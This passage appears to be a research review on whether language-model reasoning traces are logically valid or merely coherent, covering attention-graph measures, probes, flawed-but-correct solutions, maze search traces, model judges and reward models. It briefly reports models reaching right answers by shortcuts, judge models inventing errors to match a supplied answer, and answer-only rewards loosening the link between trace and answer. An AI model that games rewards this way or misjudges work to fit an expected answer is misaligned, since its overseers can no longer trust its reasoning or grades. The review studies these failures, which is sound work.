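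- **High-frequency energy ratio**: the share of the hidden states' energy, or sum of squares, that lies in the sharper half of the patterns. Two linked tokens with values 3 and 1 have a common part (2 and 2) and a contrasting part (1 and −1), so the ratio is (1² + 1²) / (3² + 1²) = 0.2.
- **Fiedler value**: the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. It is 0 if the tokens fall into two groups with no link between them, and it is high when the graph is hard to cut in two.

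Noël expected valid proofs to have a lower energy ratio and a higher Fiedler value than invalid ones. Neither formula has a term for premises or conclusions, so only experiments can establish whether the two measures correlate with validity.

Noël had seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters read 454 existing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the energy ratio averaged 0.17 for valid proofs and 0.33 for invalid ones. Accuracy was between 86% and 96% with the measure, layer and threshold tuned on all the data. More reliable tests tuned these choices on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy in these tests was 83 to 86% in nested cross-validation, which repeats the split several times, and 74 to 84% on a single held-out set. Always answering "invalid" would have scored 57%.

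### Does the attention signal track validity?

In the original data, people wrote all 154 valid proofs and models wrote all 300 invalid ones, so a detector could do well by telling human writing from model writing.

Noël also revised the labels after running the detector. Where the detector accepted a proof that Lean had rejected, Noël inspected the proof and often found the mathematics sound. In one case, Lean had timed out. Noël concludes that the signal tracks "Platonic validity", meaning logical coherence regardless of a compiler's technical demands. The main results use the revised labels.

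Lean rejects some sound proofs for technical reasons, so some correction was reasonable. But Noël used the detector's own verdicts to choose which proofs to relabel, so each change turned one of the detector's errors into a success. Noël describes no similar search for sound proofs among those that both Lean and the detector rejected. The revised labels also differ between models, though a proof's validity can't depend on which model reads it. The number of proofs changed from invalid to valid was 51 with Llama-3.2-1B, 33 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 39 with Llama-3.1-8B, or 8.6% of the set. If the final threshold for Llama-3.1-8B accepted all 39, its accuracy of 94.1% would have been about 85.5% under the original labels.

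Two raters audited 51 of the relabelled proofs. They judged 65% to be essentially sound or to have failed because of missing imports and similar problems. Others had timed out or contained syntax errors, and 14% were incomplete proofs in which the model had reported failure. Yet every model's count of valid proofs rose by the full number the detector had flagged.

Noël ran two controls for authorship. The first compared 16 of the relabelled proofs with 16 model-written proofs that contained real errors. The two groups' average Fiedler values in the last layer were 1.30 standard deviations apart. No other measure differed significantly. This is weak evidence, because there were only 32 proofs and the detector had picked half of them for looking valid.

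The second control is better because it damaged the logic of human proofs but left the human style in place. Noël made 40 corrupted versions by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the energy ratio rose from 0.331 to 0.378, an effect size of 1.10. In the main data, the ratio in that layer averaged 0.332 for valid proofs and 0.450 for invalid ones, so corrupting a human proof reproduced about 40% of the difference. The rest might reflect authorship, or the model-written proofs might be more badly broken. Deleting a step also makes a text less predictable. Separating that effect from the loss of validity would require a comparison with edits of the same size that keep the proof valid.

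The best evidence for the method comes from proof search, because one model writes all the candidates. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 proofs for each theorem. Choosing the proof with the lowest energy ratio succeeded on 34.2% of theorems, compared with 29.8% for choosing the proof the model considered most probable and 22.4% for choosing at random. Combining the ratio with the model's probability gave 37.1%, so each seems to carry information that the other lacks. The probability was slightly better than the ratio at classifying proofs, though, with an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.962.

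The signal is much weaker in ordinary prose. On 227 traces for MATH problems, the effect size for Llama-3.2-1B fell from 3.02 to 0.78. The detector's accuracy was 77.1%, about one trace better than the 76.6% it would have scored by always giving the more common label. On a balanced set of 106 traces, it reached 68.4%. Noël therefore limits the claims to formal proofs, the one kind of reasoning computers can already check.

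### Finding the wrong step

Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave Noël's measures a harder test. They took solutions from ProcessBench and ran each one through the model that had written it. This removes the difference in authorship. A classifier then received the spectral measures from every layer and flagged steps that it judged wrong. If a is the share of correct solutions with no flagged step, and b is the share of faulty solutions in which the first flag falls exactly on the first error that human annotators marked, the score is

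2ab / (a + b).

Kim and colleagues compared this classifier with three that use hidden states. They also added a new measure to each, the *curvature* of the attention graph, which compares a link's strength with that of the links on either side.

| What the classifier reads | Score | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Noël's spectral measures | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Hidden state of the step's last token, linear classifier | 0.183 | 0.191 |
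| Hidden state of the step's last token, small network | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| Hidden states of all the step's tokens | 0.293 | 0.347 |

Noël's measures did best of the four before the addition, so the pattern of attention carries some information about faulty steps. But they still scored low. If a and b were equal, a score of 0.35 would mean that the classifier flagged an error in 65% of correct solutions and failed to locate the error in 65% of faulty ones. Small training sets are probably part of the reason, since Kim and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of model and problem set, and each combination had only 22 to 164 solutions. They also caution that an unusual curvature does not by itself indicate an error.

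Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to reconstruct the computation behind each step. Their method has four stages:

1. Replace one component of each layer with a *transcoder*, a substitute trained to give nearly the same output by way of a few active features. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
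2. Trace backwards from the output to find which features and input tokens influenced it, and how strongly. The result is an *attribution graph*.
3. Describe the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers and with how many connections.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

They applied it to steps that Llama-3.1-8B wrote while evaluating true-or-false expressions, doing arithmetic and solving GSM8K word problems. A program labelled the steps in the first two tasks. A larger Llama model labelled those in the word problems, and the researchers checked a substantial part of its labels by hand. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong steps.

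| Detector | True-or-false expressions | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the step's average hidden state | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Best rival method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Graph classifier | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Graph classifier trained on one of the other tasks | 0.46–0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.44–0.57 |

The graph classifier outperformed every method it was compared with, by a wide margin in arithmetic. But it is far from usable for checking word problems, because a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps would also flag 80% of the right ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for practical use and offer it as a scientific instrument.

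The last row of the table matters most for the question of validity. The detector lost much of its accuracy on a new task, and in two cases did worse than guessing. A detector that had found a general mark of invalid reasoning would have kept working, so this one seems to have learned how this model goes wrong at specific tasks. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance, which shows that one classifier can learn several patterns of failure, but it needs training examples of each.

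Zhao and colleagues also intervened in the computation, which let them test causes as well as correlations. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found that 5 + 9 = 14, then wrote 7 × 14 = 98. Like trace C's sum, that multiplication is correct but is the wrong step at that point. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the flag to an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that researchers can use the graph to find a cause of a bad step, but not how often this works.

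### Flawed solutions with right answers

In most collections of traces, bad reasoning and wrong answers tend to occur together, so a detector of wrong answers can pass for a detector of invalid reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset that separates them. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions and damaged the reasoning in one of four ways, leaving the right answer in place:

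- **Missing premise**: they removed a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that nobody has given.
- **Shuffled steps**: they put the steps in random order.
- **Missing step**: they deleted an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning**: a language model wrote a pompous argument that asserts the answer without deriving it.

This gave 1,001 flawed solutions. Nine reasoning models used a rubric with worked examples to grade them from 0 to 3, and Sun and colleagues counted a 3 as an endorsement. OpenAI's o1 endorsed 74.8% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 48.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.1% and Claude Fable 5 16.6%, the lowest rate of the nine. The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also recognised at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

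Sun and colleagues call this difference between solving and grading a *production-evaluation gap*. Among 195 people given the easier problems, accuracy was 80.8% at solving and 74.5% at grading the flawed solutions, a gap of only 6 points. According to a second language model's classification of the graders' written reasoning, graders often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or made up a justification for it. The classification agreed with human labels in about three-quarters of cases.

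How bad the result is depends on what counts as invalid. One damaged solution concerns a 60-mile bicycle trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. It goes straight from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to the conclusion that the stops were 25 miles apart. The subtraction of 15 is missing, but the conclusion follows from the question. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, this solution is valid but not coherent, and the same is true of many shuffled ones. A grader who lets it pass has ignored the rubric, which penalises logical leaps, but has not accepted a false inference. People also did little better than chance on solutions with missing steps.

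In Sun and colleagues' more detailed results for three open-weight models, the failures concentrate in these debatable categories. The second column of the table gives the share of flawed solutions that the models rejected, and the third gives the share that a linear probe identified as flawed from the models' hidden states.

| Flaw | Rejected by the model | Identified by the probe |
|---|---|---|
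| Circular reasoning | 88–100% | 96–98% |
| Missing premise | 63–73% | 66–78% |
| Shuffled steps | 17–50% | 84–93% |
| Missing step | 14–41% | 57–70% |

The models rejected most of the circular arguments. They did less well on missing premises, where a lenient reading is harder to defend because the solution uses facts that are not in the question. None of the four categories covers a trace like C, in which a wrong method happens to produce the right number.

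### What the probes detect

The probes that did fairly well on self-consistent errors were trained on labels that marked wrong answers, whereas Sun and colleagues trained theirs on labels that marked flawed reasoning. They recorded hidden states at the last token of each solution, before the model began grading, and first trained a probe on sound solutions that the model went on to accept and flawed ones that it went on to reject. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe classified 89% of new cases of these two kinds correctly, but it was right less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model accepted.

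They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning. But the true label and the model's verdict were the same in both groups used to train the probe, so it may have learned to predict the verdict rather than the true label. When the two differed, the probe's output mostly matched the verdict.

A further experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Sun and colleagues applied probes at ten points while GPT-OSS-20B wrote out its assessment. For flawed solutions that the model ended up accepting, the probes' probability of validity rose from near 50% to above 80%. They interpret this as the right answer gradually overriding the model's representation of the flaw. The rise could also occur if the model had not yet reached a verdict at the start and the probes were tracking its progress towards one.

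The probe in the table above was a fairer test, because it was also trained on flawed solutions that the models had accepted. Sun and colleagues report that its average accuracy on these solutions was near chance for GPT-OSS-20B, but accuracy varied widely between kinds of flaw. The model rejected only 23% of the shuffled solutions, while the probe identified 84%. If both figures cover the same solutions, the probe caught at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted. The model's hidden states therefore contained information about the disorder that did not affect its verdict.

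That information may have little to do with logic. A probe that has seen shuffled solutions in training can learn a superficial sign of shuffling, such as a solution that does not end with its final calculation. It could recognise the circular arguments just as easily by their inflated style. Sun and colleagues retrained their probes on random labels and found that accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the real labels correspond to something in the hidden states. That could still be style rather than validity, because random labels break the link with both. A better test would be to train the probe on three kinds of flaw and try it on the fourth. The graph classifier had trouble with new tasks, which is a reason to expect the probe to score much lower on this test.

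Sun and colleagues tested whether a solution's answer influences a model's verdict on the solution. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and replaced the hidden states at the position of the answer with those from a copy whose answer was too high by one. Across four models, this changed 52 to 86% of the verdicts to "incorrect", so the answer clearly has a strong effect on the verdict. It is less clear that the right answer had kept the models from detecting the flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway. In one published example, the model rejected the altered solution because a coefficient was wrong, not because the argument leading up to it was empty.

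Models can also confuse validity with whether a claim is believable. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), models represent the two in very similar ways. The more similar the representations are, the more a model's judgements of validity depend on what the argument is about. Altering the representation of one also changes judgements of the other. Models that write out their reasoning make fewer such errors, though their representations overlap in the same way.

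The paper suggests that training data may be responsible, because most valid arguments people write also have true premises. A probe trained on ordinary text would face the same difficulty. To find out which property it had learned, researchers would need arguments that have only one of the two, like the valid one about golden toasters and the invalid one about John Paul II.

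## Is a trace that reads as coherent also logically valid?

Most people who rely on a reasoning trace can check it only by reading it for mistakes. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) bases a measure, trace coherence, on this kind of reading and uses it to study how training that rewards only a model's answers affects its steps.

They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K's grade-school problems with a verifiable reward. GPT-4o then translated each trace into first-order logic and looked for four kinds of error:

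- **False premise**: the trace misreads the problem or assumes something unreasonable, such as treating a monthly salary as an annual one.
- **False rule**: the trace uses the wrong operation, draws an inference that doesn't follow or skips a necessary step. In one example, 80 students like basketball, 60 like chess and 40 like both, and the trace gives 140 as the number who like at least one.
- **Calculator error**: the arithmetic is wrong, as in "one-third of 9 = 4".
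- **Format error**: the final answer is not in the required box.

A trace with none of these errors counts as coherent. About 85% of traces were coherent on problems the model solved only after training, compared with 96% on problems it solved both before and after. Samineni and colleagues conclude that training on right answers improves local coherence, which they distinguish from validity.

The 85% has no useful baseline because Samineni and colleagues counted coherence only where the answer was right. The untrained model got the newly solved problems wrong, so it scores 0% on them by definition. The trained model also did better on the problems that both versions solved, which is a fairer comparison.

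The experiment counted only traces with right answers, so its data also can't include a coherent trace with a wrong answer, although according to the paper's abstract, training can improve coherence without producing correct solutions. The experiment didn't measure validity separately either, but the error types cover most of what validity and soundness require. For example, trace C's error would count as a false rule and trace B's as a false premise. If a perfect judge found none of these errors in a short arithmetic trace, the trace would be sound. In this experiment, coherence and validity differ mainly where GPT-4o missed an error.

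GPT-4o probably missed many errors. It matched human labels 57.8% of the time on a test set with 100 error-free traces and 25 traces for each type of error. Always answering "no error" would have scored about 50%. Some of the mismatch comes from format errors, which have no bearing on validity. But the prompt included an instruction not to flag an error when in doubt, which tends to raise coherence scores. GPT-4o also judged its own logical formulas, although a formal prover could have checked them. Samineni and colleagues are right to separate coherence from validity, but their definitions support the separation more than their data do.

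### Right answers with invalid steps

Experts who mark errors by hand provide better evidence. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise check 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The paper gives four rates at which solutions with right answers contained an error, and the highest is the 51.8% quoted earlier for olympiad-level problems.

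| Problem set | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

The rate rose with difficulty for all the models. Zheng and colleagues counted missing justifications as errors, so some of the 51.8% may have gaps in the argument but no false inference. But they discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts, out of at most five, gave the same verdict. Two experts who both saw an error but placed it in different steps counted as disagreeing, so the discarded solutions were probably flawed more often than the rest. That would make the published rates too low.

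Newer models also reach right answers through wrong steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. This rate can't be compared directly with the 51.8%, because Yeadon and colleagues did not count an omitted proof as an error. The rate is also uncertain, because physicists and a pair of language models labelled the solutions separately and agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution had an error. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 solutions counted as having a false step.

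The same labels show that the quality of a trace can predict very well whether its answer is right. All 130 solutions without a false step had the right answer, compared with 24 of the 107 with a false step (22%). The first result is almost a logical necessity, because a trace that makes no false claim about the problem, the physics or its own earlier steps can hardly end in a false answer. But a right answer does not show that the trace is free of errors, since those 24 solutions reached one despite a false step.

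In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues also asked annotators to rate how coherent each solution was. The annotators gave the same rating in 92% of cases, and the researchers dropped the question. The pilot covered only 18 solutions, but it suggests that leading models write so fluently that readers can no longer use coherence to tell their good arguments from their bad ones. In the main study, 45% of the solutions had a false step.

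A trace can also fail to establish its answer even when every step is true. For example, a model might recall a chemical compound and show that it fits one measurement, but never rule out other compounds that would also fit. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this and similar shortcuts "solution hacking". They estimate that it occurs in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. For GPT-5.5, it accounted for 21% of the answers that counted as correct. The true rates may be higher, because their automatic detector found only 61% of the cases that experts identified.

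But not every "hack" is invalid. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, and tries primes near that value until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of using the number theory the problem was meant to test. Yet a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. Their rates therefore measure how often models avoid the intended method, including some cases where the reasoning is valid.

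They also tested an instruction that discourages shortcuts and lets the model abstain. On a set of hard mathematics problems, right answers reached by a shortcut fell from 9.4% of problems to 2.1%. Properly derived right answers fell too, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

A wrong step does less harm if nothing depends on it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps of a trace serve as premises for others. In traces for AIME problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the final answer did not rely on about 89% of the wrong steps. Two annotating models gave almost the same figure. The share of traces with at least one error may therefore overstate how often a right answer lacks valid support.

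### Mazes, where a program can check every step

Experts disagree about whether reasoning steps written in ordinary language are valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it and the resulting path.

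The records come from a standard algorithm called A*. It keeps a list of open squares, which it has reached but not yet explored, and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It closes that square, opens its neighbours and continues until it closes the goal. The trace lists every opening and closing, so a program can replay it. If the trace opens a wall, closes a square that it never opened or ends with a different path from the one the search found, the program marks the whole trace as invalid.

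Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on correct traces and others on *swapped* ones, which paired each maze and its correct path with a search record from a different maze. They did this for mazes without loops and for mazes with randomly placed walls. The table shows how often each model found a correct path in new mazes of the kind it had trained on and in cave-like mazes carved out by a random walk.

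| Training mazes | Traces | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, caves | Valid traces among correct paths, same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | none | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| No loops | correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| No loops | swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Random walls | correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

Writing a search record for the wrong maze helped these models at least as much as writing one for the right maze. This is strong evidence that a trace can improve a model's answers without being a valid argument for them. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra tokens act as an addition to the prompt. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They infer that the models benefit from the consistency of the training traces rather than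 their correctness. A model might get the same benefit from any regular format.

They also write of a "pronounced lack of correlation" between right answers and valid traces. Their own figures for models trained on correct traces show the opposite. Combining the accuracies with the error counts over all five kinds of test maze gives the following results:

| Model trained on correct traces | Correct path after a valid trace | Correct path after an invalid trace |
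|---|---|---|
| No loops | 98% | 3% |
| Random walls | 97% | 10% |
| Random walls, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 53% |

Some test mazes were so unfamiliar that the no-loops model failed at both the trace and the path, which widens the gap. But before reinforcement learning, validity still predicted a correct path very well. It became much less informative for the random-walls model once training rewarded correct paths. On its own kind of maze, that model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces among its correct paths fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The no-loops model also became more accurate, but its traces stayed valid about 98% of the time. Rewarding correct answers can weaken the link between valid traces and correct answers, but doesn't always do so.

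In a smaller experiment, the share of correct paths that followed a valid trace was also lower on harder mazes, falling from 88% on mazes as hard as those in training to 52% on the hardest.

A larger model that already knew natural language behaved differently, and the content of its training traces clearly mattered. Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on search records written in English. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, scoring 99.3% against 76.6% on one kind that was not in the training data. Swapped traces gave worse results than no traces on four of the five. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these preliminary results broadly consistent with those of the small models, because swapped traces still greatly improved on the untrained model. But training on paths alone, without traces, did that too.

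### Language models as judges

No replay program exists for ordinary prose, so researchers often ask a language model to judge the trace. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three formats: the judge gives a verdict on the whole trace, locates the first wrong step, or assesses one step at a time, given the question and the earlier steps.

Zheng and colleagues tested the second format. One solution in their collection relies on the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The model QwQ-32B-Preview tried the rule with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs and correctly identified the faulty step. On a score from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy on sound and flawed solutions, GPT-4o scored 79.2 on GSM8K but 53.5 on Omni-MATH. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers and scored 93.2 and 82.4. These are old models, but the pattern is a concern for judge-based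 scoring because the judges did worst on the problems where right answers most often came with wrong steps.

Averaging the scores for individual steps can also hide an invalid argument. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three language models score each step as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a trace counts as flawed if its average is below 0.8. A ten-step trace with one step scored 0 and the rest scored 1 averages 0.9 and passes, even if its conclusion depends on the wrong step.

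Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, grade only the traces in which a model is most confident. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample 16 traces for each problem.
2. Calculate the confidence of each trace as the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens.
3. Keep the most confident 10% of the traces.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini score a sample of these from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality.

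The score of a trace is

¼ × Σ (s_d − 1)/4,

where s_d is its mark on dimension d. The rubric defines "faithfulness" as reasoning that is "internally consistent, follows logical rules" and stays on the problem. That is a judgement about the text alone, so trace D could get full marks for it.

The score can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both solved 63.6% of the problems in a subset of MATH, but scored 94.0 and 77.5 out of 100 on their most confident traces. Across nine models, the score on one benchmark also correlated with accuracy on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.42. This is some evidence that the quality of a model's traces predicts how well it does on other problems.

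It is less clear which quality the judge measures. Marks for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated at 0.90 to 0.98, and ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as the full score. The three marks GPT-4o-mini gives a trace seem to reflect a single overall judgment. Its marks were within one point of a human's 78% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a five-point scale, because a judge that always gave 3 would pass whenever the human gave 2, 3 or 4.

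Two of the published examples show how this impression can differ from validity. In the first, a model has to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132. It first gets 4 for the factor, doubts the result, then factorises both numbers properly and gets 12, which leads to the correct answer of 23. The judge gave this trace 2 out of 5 on every dimension. The trace contains an error and a contradiction, but also a valid derivation of its answer. In the second, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning divides 249 pages by 3 days, gets 83, and then repeats variations of "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. The trace scored 2 for faithfulness and 1 for coherence. The repetition makes it very hard to read but does not affect the logic of the division.

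The judge also sees the right answer, which can make it look better at checking reasoning than it is. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in their physics solutions, with and without the true answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a model flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Knowing the answer raised this from 0.637 to 0.796. But nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

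They then told seven of the models that a false answer was correct. When the false answer matched that of a flawed solution, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error in the middle of the derivation, where there was none. The models were mostly comparing the solution's answer with the one they had been given, then finding fault with the reasoning if the two differed. Models in the experiments by Sun and colleagues similarly accepted damaged solutions that had right answers.

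### Does the answer follow from the trace?

Some questions have no agreed answer to compare with. For these, Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, proposes a more limited check on transcripts from AI safety tests. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the trace and decides whether the final answer reflects what the trace concluded. It considers six kinds of inconsistency in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits:

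1. **Absent reasoning**: the text doesn't engage with the question.
2. **Contradictory reasoning**: the trace argues for incompatible conclusions.
3. **Apparent confusion**: the trace is incoherent and leads nowhere.
4. **Reasoning reversal**: the trace concludes one thing and the answer states another.
5. **Reasoning abandonment**: the answer ignores specific points that the trace raised.
6. **Perfunctory reasoning**: the trace is too thin to have produced such a specific answer.

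Santano first tested the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts. Most of the inconsistent ones were made by altering a real transcript. When the scanner reported an inconsistency, it was right 96% of the time, and it found 71% of the inconsistencies. But it did not label any of the five cases of contradictory reasoning as contradictory reasoning. This category is the closest to trace coherence, so the scanner is weakest on the kind of inconsistency one might most want it to identify when testing the steps.

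Santano then applied it to three models. On open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1% of transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 10% from GPT-OSS-120B. On multiple-choice questions about a model's own situation, the rates ranged from 2% to 26%. The highest was for Gemini, on questions about which stage of the model's development a piece of text came from. In one case, the reasoning ended in favour of "evaluation", but the answer was "pretraining". On a further test, the rate was 0% for all three models, but this result comes from a single scenario.

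Most of Gemini's flags on that set were for perfunctory reasoning, which may have looked thin because Google's interface returned only a summary of what the model had written. Most of DeepSeek's flags on two of the other sets were for absent reasoning, and the transcript in the published example contains no trace. The high rates therefore don't mean that answers often contradicted the reasoning.

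A trace can also pass the scanner with bad reasoning. Santano's instructions rule out any check of factual correctness, and the scanner doesn't test whether each step follows from the ones before it. Traces B, C and D would all pass, because each gives the answer its steps arrive at.

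## Do learned reward models check logic or only coherence?

Developers use the scores of trained reward models to choose among sampled reasoning traces or to reward a model in reinforcement learning. If the scores reflected only coherence, both uses would favour coherent traces whether or not they were valid.

### How reward models learn to score

An *outcome reward model* gives one probability, that the final answer is right, and a process reward model gives one for each step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the two as

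p = ORM(q, x) and pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ),

where q is the question, x is the solution and xₜ is its step number t. Both kinds of model learn from labels. If z is 1 for a correct item and 0 for an incorrect one, and r is the model's estimate, training minimises the sum over all items of

−[z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)],

which is small when r is close to z.

Labels for an outcome model usually come from comparing the final answer with a reference. Labels for steps come from people, another language model acting as judge, or *Monte Carlo estimation*. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked 800,000 steps. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer. This measures the chance of eventual success, so trace C's invalid sum would pass.

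Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label. They tested how often each model picked a right answer from eight samples, and how well it located the first wrong step in ProcessBench's solutions, scored from 0 to 100.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answer picked | Locating wrong steps |
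|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three models differed little at picking answers, and a plain majority vote did slightly better than all of them, scoring 66.2%. But the model that was best at finding wrong steps was the worst at picking answers, so success at picking answers is poor evidence that a reward model checks steps.

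To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, their product is 0.22, their minimum is 0.3 and the last score is 0.9. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which treats the result as the probability that every step is correct. Choosing among 1,860 samples per problem, their model solved 78.2% of a set of MATH problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score works better for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, because these models estimate the chance of eventual success, so the last score already takes the earlier steps into account. A process model used in this way is close to an outcome model. The minimum can also depend mainly on the answer, since in four open models the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

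### Removing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the question made little difference to reward models' scores, even though checking whether a solution is sound requires the question. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores much more, especially on grade-school problems. Cutting steps from the solution also had a larger effect than removing the question, and the scores changed most when only the final answer remained. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem.

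They also had the reward models pick solutions using the altered inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of math problems. The two Skywork process models chose among 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the two Llama reward models chose among eight by a much weaker Llama model.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
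|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single sample) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

The smaller Skywork model scored 66.5 with the question and 66.1 without it. Even with the question, it gained only 2.1 points over a single sample, so it had little gain to lose. The Llama columns are more informative because the reward models there added 8 to 10 points. About a quarter of that gain disappeared when Xu and colleagues removed the question.

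The loss may have been limited because a solution usually restates its problem. Anyone who reads trace A ("12 pens make 4 groups of 3. Each group costs 4 pounds") can guess the question and check the arithmetic. Removing the question hides only errors that come from misreading it, as in trace B. If these are a minority of errors, even a perfect checker would do only slightly worse without the question.

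The last row of the table also suggests that reward models take the question into account. With a question from another problem, the Llama models did slightly worse than no selection. A reward model that used only the solution would have made the same choices whatever the question was.

A perfect logic checker would also react to most of the other changes. Changing the numbers in the question turns a sound solution into one like trace B, and removing half the steps leaves the answer unsupported. So these experiments show that reward models respond to inconsistency, but they can't show that the models respond to nothing else. Testing that requires solutions that still read well but have broken logic.

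### Rewording and corrupted reasoning

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) built such solutions by having GPT-4o alter ones from ProcessBench. They then compared the scores that two 7-billion-parameter process reward models gave before and after the changes. For Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success, they used the last step's score. For Qwen's, which looks for the first error, they used the lowest step score. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

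| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Invented assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
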